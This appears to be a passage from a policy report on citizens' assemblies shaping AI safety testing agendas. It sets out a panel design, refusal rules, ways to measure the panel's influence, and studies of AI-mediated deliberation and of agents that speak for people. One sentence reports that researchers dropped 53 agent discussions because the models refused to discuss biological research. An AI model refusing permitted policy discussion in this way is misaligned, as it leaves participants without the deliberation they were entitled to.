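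A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult huge numbers of people, which could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI within months. People would then deliberate online with AI facilitators, and finally national assemblies would feed into a global one. Landemore would start with the companies because they can reach people quickly. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But one company's chatbot users are not a cross-section of the public, and Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy.

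Tang argued for assemblies again in an October interview published in Frazier (2026), *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. The argument starts from the limits of polling. Demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls indicate only broadly which rules people would support and who they think should make them. An assembly could work out these details, though they are questions more for legislators than for evaluators.

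Proposals in Britain and Ireland are also about wider policy. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent, properly funded UK assembly on AI and society. The call came from a one-day event with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI and digital technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call the following June. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its vice-chair argued for an assembly because AI affects jobs, education, healthcare and public services.

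The Irish committee's first report separately recommended a national register of AI risks. If the assembly helped decide which risks went on the register, it would have some influence over what the authorities monitored and perhaps tested.

The Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. The white paper summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that governance without public involvement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. One of five options in the *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) from Connected by Data, the British organisation that is the campaign's interim secretariat, was for regional panels to give public input to scientific reports and global summits. This could affect testing indirectly, since evaluators may pay more attention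 to risks covered in a major scientific report.

Panels may soon be able to influence tests more directly by advising the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building this authority to coordinate testing before release, so a panel could reach three leading developers at once. The authority's plans are still taking shape, and past panels were more likely to have an effect when a decision was still open. But the companies will fund the authority, and Austin points out that nobody would oversee it. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but Austin notes that a government regulator oversees that body. The three companies could therefore ignore a panel together.

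### An illustrative design with three reserved tests

In an illustrative design with invented numbers, an independent evaluator runs 20 test projects a year and reserves three for the risks that a panel of 40 people ranks highest. An evaluator is a more promising host for the panel than a developer because it controls its own list of projects and can test publicly available models without permission.

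1. The evaluator publishes its promise, which guarantees the three projects at least 15% of its testing budget and staff time. It also ranks the 20 projects it would otherwise run and deposits the list with an outside body.
2. An independent organiser recruits the panel by lottery, balancing members' attitudes to AI as well as their age, sex, education and region.
3. At a first weekend, members study the evaluator's list of risks, question witnesses and add risks of their own.
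4. Experts write a summary sheet for each risk, and at a second weekend members rank the risks by the Carnegie Mellon method.
5. Experts draft a test for each of the top risks. Members meet for one more day to check that the tests still address their concerns.
6. The evaluator accepts or refuses each test and publishes its reasons. If it refuses one, the place goes to the panel's next choice.
7. The evaluator drops the lowest-ranked projects on its own list to make room, runs the panel's tests and reports the results to the members.

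The guaranteed share of the budget prevents the evaluator from keeping its promise by running three trivial tests. Under the rule in step 6, the evaluator gains nothing by refusing a test, because it can't give the place to a project of its own. Step 7 limits the harm from a bad choice by the panel, since the tests dropped to make room are the ones the evaluator considered least important.

### Turning a concern into a measurable test

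Experts could easily change what a panel meant when they draft the tests. Suppose members worry that people will stop checking what chatbots tell them about their health. An expert might propose measuring how often a model gives wrong medical answers. That test would be easy to run but would not show whether people check the answers.

A closer test would give two groups of adults the same wrong answer to a health question. One group would get it from a chatbot and the other from an ordinary web page, and everyone could look for other sources. The researchers would compare how many people in each group accepted the answer without checking, then tell everyone the correct one. If 40% accepted it from the web page and 50% from the chatbot, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

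Members should see both proposals and say which one captures their concern. They should also help decide in advance how large a difference would be a problem, since this is partly a value judgement.

### A duty to respond with reasons

OpenAI promised to respond to the 2023 survey on AI risks, and it responded without naming a test. A stronger duty would specify what a response must contain. In this design, the evaluator has 30 days to reply to each recommendation. The reply must quote the recommendation and state the evaluator's decision, the evidence for that decision and what would change the evaluator's mind.

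The evaluator also lists its grounds for refusal before the panel meets. It can refuse if another organisation is already running the same test, nobody has a valid way to measure the harm, the test would endanger people, a developer has denied the necessary access, or the cost exceeds a published limit. For each ground, the evaluator must give a fact that outsiders can check, such as the name of the other organisation or the developer. If the evaluator says a measure is too unreliable, critics can compare it with the measures in the other 17 projects.

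Even if required to give reasons for a refusal, a determined evaluator could always find a plausible excuse. An outside specialist in measurement could review each refusal with two panel members and publish a short opinion. The evaluator would still make the final decision, but would have to do so publicly.

### A calendar, and how it compares with model releases

| Month | Panel | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
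| 1 to 2 | The organiser sends invitations and draws lots | Publishes its promise and deposits its list |
| 3 | First weekend: learning and adding risks | Commissions summary sheets |
| 4 | Second weekend: ranking | Commissions draft tests |
| 5 | One day: checking the tests | Revises the tests |
| 6 | Members receive the replies | Publishes its reasons and final agenda |
| 7 to 18 | Members receive results as they arrive | Runs the tests |

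The first round would probably take longer than this schedule allows, since Danish organisers spent at least six months on preparation alone. The time required of members is realistic, however. New America reports that members of the Snohomish County assembly worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 to 35 hours each, depending on which attendance figure is right.

Developers release models much faster than this. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5. At that pace, a developer would release two models while the panel was choosing its risks and four more during the year of testing. A panel therefore can't decide how to test a particular model before its release, but it can choose risks likely to persist from one model to the next, and the evaluator can repeat the tests. Automated tests are cheap to repeat, but the health study needs 800 people each time,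 so the evaluator might run it only once a year.

Emergencies require a different arrangement. Xiyue (2026) suggests in *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* that an assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance and let officials act quickly within them. For example, the panel could allow the evaluator to postpone a reserved test for up to three months if a new model seemed able to help someone make a pathogen. The evaluator could also use its other 17 projects as it saw fit.

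### Testing whether the panel changed the agenda

Counting the reserved tests would overstate the panel's additional influence if the evaluator would have run some of them anyway. The list it deposited in the first month shows what it had planned. A similar evaluator without a panel shows what might have changed regardless, because the same incidents, lawsuits and research trends would affect both. The second evaluator would deposit a list at the same time, and researchers would compare how the two agendas changed:

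additional influence = change with a panel − change without a panel

Suppose the results look like this:

| Projects on the panel's top three risks | Deposited list | Final agenda | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with a panel | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Evaluator without a panel | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The panel's estimated effect is 2 − 1, or one project. All three of the panel's risks are on the final agenda, but one was already on the list of the panel's evaluator, and the other evaluator's experience suggests that the panel's evaluator would have added another without a panel.

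The researchers should publicly register their plan before the panel meets, including how they will decide whether a project matches a risk. The people who make that judgement should not know which evaluator each agenda came from. The researchers should also commit to reporting each project's budget, which projects the evaluator dropped, and whether the new tests continued into a second year. If the panel's estimated effect is zero, they should report that it made no measurable difference to the agenda, even if its members enjoyed taking part.

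This comparison includes too few evaluators for a statistical conclusion, since the two could diverge for many other reasons. The second evaluator might copy the panel's ranking, which would make the panel's influence look smaller, so the organisers should keep the ranking private until both agendas are final. The first evaluator could also leave popular risks off its deposited list to make the panel look important. Comparing the list with the previous year's agenda would help expose this.

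A lottery would provide stronger evidence about effects beyond the evaluator. The panel could choose six risks, and the organisers could draw lots to decide which three the evaluator would test for. Suppose developers later began testing for exactly three of the six. If the evaluator's tests had no effect on developers' choices, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that these matched the three drawn. Repeating the lottery for several years would make the evidence more convincing. But the panel's first choice would sometimes not be drawn, which would make the evaluator's promise less attractive to members.

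Researchers should also have a representative sample of the public rank the same risks in a survey. If the survey produced the same top three as the panel, the evaluator could get the same priorities for much less money.

### Expertise, secrecy, mandate and cost

Xiyue's proposal to give lay people only some of the work is a good answer to the objection that they lack expertise. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it should accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident requires specialists and has to happen quickly, so assemblies are poorly suited to it. The illustrative design divides the work similarly.

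Secrecy is harder to deal with. Xiyue warns that giving an assembly the details of a technical incident could create information hazards, meaning the details could help someone cause harm. This hardly matters for many harms to ordinary users, because researchers can study them with publicly available models. But the panel would have to rely on a specialist it trusted or make conditional recommendations about biological weapons or deception in unreleased models. The reserved tests would therefore probably go mostly to harms that users experience directly, and the panel would have less influence over tests for the most severe risks.

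The panel's mandate is also open to challenge. Austin quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, but nobody would have elected the panel either. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The University of Edinburgh cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. These results suggest that people want oversight and a say, but not necessarily that they want strangers chosen by lottery to speak for them.

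A panel that chooses three tests needs only a modest mandate, which the evaluator's funders could grant. A global assembly on the pace of AI would need a much stronger one, because its conclusions could affect people everywhere. Even the smaller panel should not overstate whose views it represents. If all its members came from Britain, it could tell the evaluator little about what users in India or Nigeria wanted.

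The cost of a panel matters most for small evaluators. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments to members limit how many people can take part in traditional deliberation. If a panel cost $400,000, it would add 4% to a testing budget of $10 million but 20% to one of $2 million. Several small evaluators could share one panel, and each could reserve tests for the risks the panel ranks highest.

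### Could AI help the members deliberate?

The best-known attempt to speed up deliberation with AI is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its developers published their experiments in 2024. Several of them also worked on *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which examines what such a system could do for democracy. Most of the 2026 team work at Google DeepMind, so they have a stake in the technology, but they are frank about its limits.

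In the experiments, groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the top statements. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner and later chose between it and a revised version. Each question took about 15 minutes.

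The simulated election helps the system find statements that most people can accept. Suppose two of five members would rank three statements in the order A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and the fifth would put B first. B has the fewest first choices, but it beats both A and C by three votes to two in head-to-head comparisons. The Schulze method, a voting rule suited to this kind of system, would therefore choose B.

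The researchers trained the system with 2,110 British participants from an online platform. People endorsed its statements more than statements written by human mediators, and it produced them in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar results in a sample that matched the British population. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportionate weight, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their share.

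These results are promising for drafting, but the experiments were very different from a panel on AI testing. Participants never spoke to one another, and the system did not check whether their opinions rested on accurate information. It also assumed they were honest. Tessler and colleagues say it is unknown how people would behave if a real decision depended on the outcome. Someone who wanted a particular test funded would have a reason to exaggerate.

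Larger groups would create further difficulties. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 online tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at each level. Without these checks, it would be hard to tell whether a statement included opinions nobody had expressed. A system that aimed only for broad approval might also produce statements too bland to guide a test.

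In the illustrative design, a system like this could draft the wording of each concern for members to correct, which would reduce the pressure of writing a report overnight. It should not choose the three risks, because the evaluator needs to know where members disagree as well as what they can all accept. Members also should not have to rely on a system from a company whose models they might want tested.

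AI could also let more people suggest risks. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a professor in Seoul describes a climate policy assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents. Other citizens could submit opinions online, and AI sorted and summarised them for the assembly. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. Organisers could guard against this by giving members a random sample of the original comments along with the summary.

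### What happens when AI agents speak for people?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then joins a discussion with other agents, while another AI system writes the policy. Because the subject was AI safety, this work is closer to an evaluation agenda than the Habermas Machine experiments were.

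The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people and drafted general policy statements. The agents agreed as early as the rules allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers therefore gave the agents the harder task of dividing a budget among four safety priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions and measured each simulated person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that person wanted:

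similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and their group settled on 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a panel run this way, a person could lose influence because of the speaking order or because the organisers had assigned their agent a different company's model. The researchers also had to drop 53 discussions because models refused to discuss biological research, which would be a serious gap in a panel on AI risks.

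In the final experiment, 746 Americans each tried three processes and rated their satisfaction out of 10. They gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. The researchers emphasise that having an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part directly. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and the study's effect sizes give lower figures for the other two measures of satisfaction.

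| Measure | Share of the gap closed by agents |
|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three processes | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 40% |

None of the processes brought human participants together, so the experiment did not compare agents with a real panel. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, half preferred it and half preferred an agent. The study also measured how people felt about the process, which is different from whether the agents reached the decision those people would have reached together. One participant thought their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

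### Why prediction is not consent

If an AI system could predict every vote that a panel would cast, an evaluator could learn the panel's priorities without inviting anyone, but it would not have anyone's consent. People can consent only if they know what is being proposed and can refuse it. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would accept an operation still has to ask. Doctors sometimes rely on a prediction when a patient is unconscious, but an evaluator with six months to plan its tests has time to ask a panel.

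A simulated person can't tell a journalist that the evaluator ignored the recommendations, or notice that a test no longer addresses the original concern. Real members can also change their minds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. A simulation based on someone's earlier opinions may miss such changes.

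Evaluators also cannot assume that predictions will be accurate. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and showed less moral diversity. Such errors would do the most harm to people with unusual views, who may also be the most likely to name a risk that experts have missed.

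A real panel cannot consent on behalf of the whole public either, because the 40 members can agree only for themselves and most other people will never have heard of them. Its weaker claim to legitimacy is that everyone in the population had some chance of being invited, and that the members spoke for themselves and can object in public. That seems enough to justify giving the panel a say over three tests.

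Agents that real people instruct are somewhere between a simulation and a panel. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes Habermolt, a system from Singapore in which users can read what their agents have said and correct it at any time. This is like appointing a proxy, and the user's consent is meaningful as long as the user can follow what the agent does. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also consider confidential information that companies cannot share with the public. That might reduce the secrecy problem, but users could no longer check why their agents had agreed to something, and the company would decide what the agents saw.

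Other researchers also object to replacing people. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that substitute for genuine participation. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help citizens find information and express their views but stay out of formal decisions. Weinberg (2026) thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

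In the illustrative design, organisers could still use simulations to rehearse the briefing and look for missing arguments. They could also have an AI system predict the panel's top three risks and deposit the prediction before the first weekend. If the predictions were wrong, researchers would learn what the meeting had added. If they were right for several consecutive years, the evaluator might convene a panel less often, but it would still need to check the predictions with people from time to time.
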